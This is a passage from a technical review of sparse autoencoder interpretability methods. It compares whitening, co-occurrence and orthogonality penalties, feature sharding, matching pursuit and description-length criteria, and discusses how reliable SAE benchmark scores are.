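Researchers often compare SAEs by their reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity, but in these tests that would lead them to reject the correct SAE. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest also checking the average absolute cosine between pairs of decoder directions, which was lowest at the correct limit in the artificial data. In SAEs for Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, this average rose sharply when fewer than about 200 latents were active, and sparse probing worked best near that point. Public SAEs often have fewer than 100 active latents. The check is better at ruling out very low limits than at finding the best one, because some of the curves are nearly flat over a wide range.

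### Whitening the activations

Whitening is a more direct test of Barlow's idea, since it removes all covariance from an SAE's input. In *Data Whitening Improves Sparse Autoencoder Learning*, Sarawatula and Klindt (2026) trained 20 matched pairs of SAEs on activations from Pythia-160M and Gemma 2 2B. Each SAE had 16,384 or 65,536 latents. Both SAEs in a pair had the same settings and trained on the same text in the same order, but only one received whitened activations. That SAE's sparsity penalty also applied in the whitened space, but the researchers reversed the whitening before measuring reconstruction error.

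The table shows averages over 12 pairs of SAEs with ReLU and a sparsity penalty, and 8 pairs of top-k SAEs.

| Measure | ReLU | ReLU, whitened | Top-k | Top-k, whitened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing with one latent | 0.757 | 0.812 | 0.754 | 0.809 |
| Spurious correlation removal | 0.176 | 0.271 | 0.311 | 0.304 |
| Targeted probe perturbation | 0.021 | 0.098 | 0.141 | 0.152 |
| Loss recovered | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.990 | 0.968 |
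| Variance explained | 0.813 | 0.772 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

Sparse probing improved by about the same amount in both designs. The other two interpretability measures improved only with ReLU, and even then remained below those of ordinary top-k SAEs. Reconstruction became slightly worse throughout. Sarawatula and Klindt suggest that whitening gives noisy directions the same weight as informative ones, which is also why Atick thought the retina should not whiten its input completely.

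Whitening is an invertible linear step that an ordinary encoder and decoder could build into their own weights, so it doesn't let an SAE represent anything new. It does change the course of training and the scale of the latents. With ReLU, the scale determines how much each latent adds to the penalty, which may be why whitening had more effect on ReLU SAEs. Sarawatula and Klindt compared these SAEs at equal penalty strengths rather than equal numbers of active latents, so part of the gain could come from a change in sparsity.

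They explain the benefit with a simulation of two sparse sources in two dimensions, trying about a million pairs of directions. The pairs that gave the sparsest code were the true ones only after whitening. The simulation has as many sources as dimensions, which is close to the setting of ICA, but a language model may be very different.

The experiment also does not show whether the latents became less dependent, because none of the measures tests that. Decorrelated inputs do not guarantee decorrelated latents. Before the ReLU, an SAE on Pythia-160M computes at least 16,384 linear functions of 768 numbers, and at most 768 of those functions can be uncorrelated with one another.

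### Reliability of the benchmark scores

The largest relative gains from whitening were on spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation. Chanin found both measures unreliable in an audit and advises researchers not to use them, so these gains add little evidence that whitening helps.

The sparse probing result is stronger. Chanin scored the same SAE five times with different random seeds and calculated that, for sparse probing with one latent, two single scores must differ by 0.035 before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. Whitening raised this score by an average of about 0.055 over several pairs.

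Smaller changes to an SAE are harder to assess. Chanin trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE from three random starts each. Only seven of 34 measures showed differences between the variants that clearly exceeded the noise, and four of those seven measured reconstruction. Under sparse probing with one latent, a different variant scored best for each random start. Across measures, the rankings of four very different SAEs were moderately correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, but the rankings of the similar SAEs were almost uncorrelated, with an average of 0.08.

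An SAE can also score well on probing without having found the true directions. On artificial data, a classifier allowed to use 16 latents detected single features with more than 99% accuracy for nearly every trained SAE, yet the average cosine between the SAEs' directions and the true ones ranged from 0.56 to 0.79. Better probing scores are therefore evidence that concepts have become easier to detect from a few latents, which is only part of readability.

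### Penalising latents that others can replace

A different approach changes the latents themselves. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a first and found that many latents were combinations of others. For example, an "Einstein" latent broke down into "scientist", "German" and "famous person".

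Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, turned this test into a penalty. The two SAEs train in alternation, and the main one pays a cost for every decoder direction dᵢ that the second can rebuild accurately as d̂ᵢ:

penalty = λ × average of exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / σ²)

Each term is close to one when the reconstruction is good and close to zero when it is poor. The main SAE took activations from one layer of GPT-2 Large and had 20,480 latents, with an average of 64 active per token. The second SAE had only 1,800 latents, so it had to learn directions that many of the main latents shared.

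Although the penalty acts on directions, Levinson judged it by the mean absolute correlation between latents' on-off states, taken over about 209 million pairs of latents. The table shows the results for σ² = 1, relative to an ordinary SAE.

| Penalty strength λ | Average co-occurrence | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

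The strongest penalty made co-occurrence worse. Levinson's explanation is that it forced directions apart even where their similarity reflected something real in the data.

The best result, a 7.5% reduction in average co-occurrence from 0.00227 to about 0.0021, depends heavily on the baseline. Four other ordinary SAEs averaged 0.00215, with a spread of only 0.00001, and compared with them the reduction is about 2%. The baseline was unusually high given this small spread, which Levinson argues rules out chance as an explanation for the reduction. A control with the second SAE but no penalty showed no systematic change from that baseline, which is some evidence that the penalty had an effect.

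Levinson then asked a language model to use each latent's description to tell real examples of its activity from altered ones. Scores ranged from −1 to 1, with 0 for guessing, and the average rose from 0.230 to 0.248, or 7.6%. When Levinson matched each latent with its nearest counterpart in the ordinary SAE, the new one scored higher in 51.6% of pairs. With more than 20,000 pairs, this difference is very unlikely to be chance, but a reader would hardly notice a benefit when looking at one random pair.

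Individual cases show that the penalty can separate a word's senses, and that the score measures this improvement poorly. The ordinary SAE had one latent for the word "too", whether it meant "excessively" or "also", while the penalised SAE had a latent for each sense. Most people would find the separate latents easier to understand, but they scored 0.681 and 0.174, while the combined latent scored 0.727 even though its description mentioned only "excessively".

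Low co-occurrence is also an uncertain goal because absorption, which is a fault, can look like progress. In the example of dogs and beagles, absorption reduces the size of the correlation from 0.40 to 0.11. Levinson's penalty should discourage this fault, since a direction for "beagle" that includes "dog" is easy to rebuild, but the experiments did not test for absorption.

### Penalising the angles between directions

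Other researchers penalise similar directions without considering when latents are active. This is a demand for orthogonality, not for statistical independence.

*OrtSAE* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2025) adds a penalty for pairs of latents whose directions have a high cosine similarity. The paper reports that, compared with ordinary SAEs, this gives 65% less absorption, 15% fewer latents that merge independent features, and 9% more distinct features. It also reports a 6% gain in spurious correlation removal, one of the measures Chanin advises against, and similar performance on other tasks.

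The beagle example shows why such a penalty could reduce absorption. An absorbed "beagle" direction has a cosine of 0.71 with "dog", while the true directions are orthogonal, so the penalty favours separate latents. In this example, the separate latents are easier to interpret but more dependent, with about six times the total correlation of the absorbed ones.

*Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) uses a related penalty in an SAE with two levels of latents. The penalty pushes the encoder direction of each top-level latent to be orthogonal to the decoder directions of the others. This is meant to keep several latents from representing the same concept, such as "dog". The clearest benefit was that far fewer latents went unused.

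Orthogonal directions can also make a model easier to control without making its latents easier to interpret. In *Superposition Without Interference?*, Miller, Draye and Schölkopf (2026) trained SAEs with 65,536 latents under four strengths of an orthogonality penalty, including zero. They then inserted each SAE into Gemma 2 2B, froze its decoder and fine-tuned the rest of the system on mathematical word problems. The 65,536 directions cannot all be orthogonal in 2,304 dimensions, but their typical cosine can be as low as 0.02.

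To test how well the latents control the model's output, they replaced the latent for one man's name with the latent for another while the model solved a problem. They tried every ordered pair of 12 names on 30 problems, for 3,960 cases. The new name appeared in the answer 62.2% of the time without the penalty and 74.9% of the time with the strongest penalty, and the model solved about as many problems either way. A smaller test on Llama 3.2 1B gave a similar result.

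Interpretability did not differ significantly between the penalties. A language model wrote descriptions of the latents, then tried to match each description to one of five passages. It succeeded between 37% and 47% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. With the strongest penalty, the SAE used about two thirds as many latents. The experiment retrained the language model around the SAE, so it shows that a model can work with nearly orthogonal features but doesn't show that its original features were orthogonal. Autoencoders trained on text gave related words overlapping directions, and a penalty on angles would discourage that overlap.

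### Similar directions, different tokens

Two latents can also have nearly the same direction but seldom be active together. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, call this feature sharding. In one SAE for Pythia-160M, a latent for "the" and a latent for possessives such as "whose" had directions with a cosine of 0.74. In a sample of text, the first was active 316 times, the second 57 times, and both together 7 times. Zhang and Wang added each direction to the model's activations in 18 prompts where neither latent was active. Both directions made the same next word more likely, and their effects on the model's output were very similar.

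Among pairs of latents with closely aligned directions, about a fifth were active on largely separate tokens. A co-occurrence measure would count the latents in these pairs as almost unrelated, although they have nearly the same effect on the model. In another 15% of pairs, one latent was active mostly on tokens where the other was also active, which is compatible with absorption.

The problem matters most for the latents that account for the largest share of an SAE's activity. Zhang and Wang examined more than 600 SAEs and divided the latents of each into four groups by that share. In the median SAE, latents in the top group had 1.64 times as many near-duplicates as average. They were also slightly harder to interpret. Given only a description of a latent, a language model had to rank three passages by how strongly they activated it. The model got the order exactly right 61.8% of the time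 for the top group and 64.1% for the rest, compared with 17% for guessing.

That gap is small, and two of the seven SAE designs did not show it clearly. But most benchmarks weight every latent equally, so a good average score can hide problems in the latents researchers see most often. In the median SAE, the ten most frequently active latents produced 7.8% of the activity on a typical token. Sparser SAEs tended to have more of their activity in a few latents, so increasing sparsity may not always divide features more finely.

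### Matching pursuit and hierarchies

If concepts form hierarchies, an alternative to making latents independent is to design an SAE that expects parents and children. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) does this with matching pursuit, an older algorithm from signal processing. An ordinary encoder calculates all its latents at once. A matching-pursuit SAE instead builds up its description of an activation step by step:

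1. Find the decoder direction that best matches the activation.
2. Subtract the part of the activation that lies along that direction.
3. Find the direction that best matches what is left, and repeat for a set number of steps.

On a beagle token, the SAE might select "dog" first and subtract that direction, leaving only "beagle". The remainder after each step is orthogonal to the direction just chosen, so the latents active on one token tend to have well-separated directions. Latents that are not active together can overlap. The assumption is that concepts at different levels of a hierarchy are orthogonal, while those at the same level, such as two breeds, may be similar.

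A test of this used 20 artificial concepts, with 11 parents and nine children divided equally among three of the parents. ReLU and batch top-k SAEs absorbed parents into their children. A Matryoshka SAE kept the levels apart but distorted the relations between siblings, giving them negative similarities. The matching-pursuit SAE recovered both the levels and the sibling relations as long as siblings did not overlap too much.

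On four vision models, the matching-pursuit SAE also reconstructed activations more accurately than other SAEs with a similar number of active latents. Its directions overlapped more across the whole dictionary, but those active together overlapped less. Penalizing overlap between every pair of directions would have discouraged this arrangement. On CLIP, a model that represents images and captions in the same space, ordinary SAEs mostly learned latents for one or the other, while the matching-pursuit SAE learned more latents that responded to both.

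Users can also change the number of steps after training, and the reconstruction never gets worse as steps are added. This helps when nobody knows how many features are active, though it does not correct directions that the SAE learned under the wrong limit. The procedure also does not rule out absorption. If the dictionary contains a combined direction for "dog" and "beagle", the SAE will select it first for a beagle token because it is the best match. The paper presents the method as suited to hierarchies, not as a better SAE in general, and includes no human evaluation of its latents.

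### Description length

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso discuss another way to choose between SAEs, which Ayonrinde and colleagues proposed in 2024. It uses minimum description length, a criterion from information theory, to set the number of latents and how many may be active. Among SAEs that reconstruct activations about equally well, the method selects the one whose latents take the fewest bits to write down.

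Unlike a sparsity penalty, this criterion discourages very large dictionaries. If 64 latents are active, the description of an activation has to specify which ones, and making the dictionary four times as large adds about two bits per active latent, or about 128 bits in total. A practical limitation is that the criterion can only compare SAEs with equal reconstruction error. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso point out that it cannot choose how many latents should be active in an SAE of fixed width, because changing that number also changes the error.

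The criterion is close to Barlow's minimum entropy coding, and which latents it favours depends on how they are encoded. In the beagle example, if the code treats the two latents as unrelated, recording whether each is on takes 1.10 bits per token with separate latents and 1.01 with absorption, so description length favours absorption. If the code can use the rule that "beagle" implies "dog", both versions take 0.99 bits, and description length favours neither.
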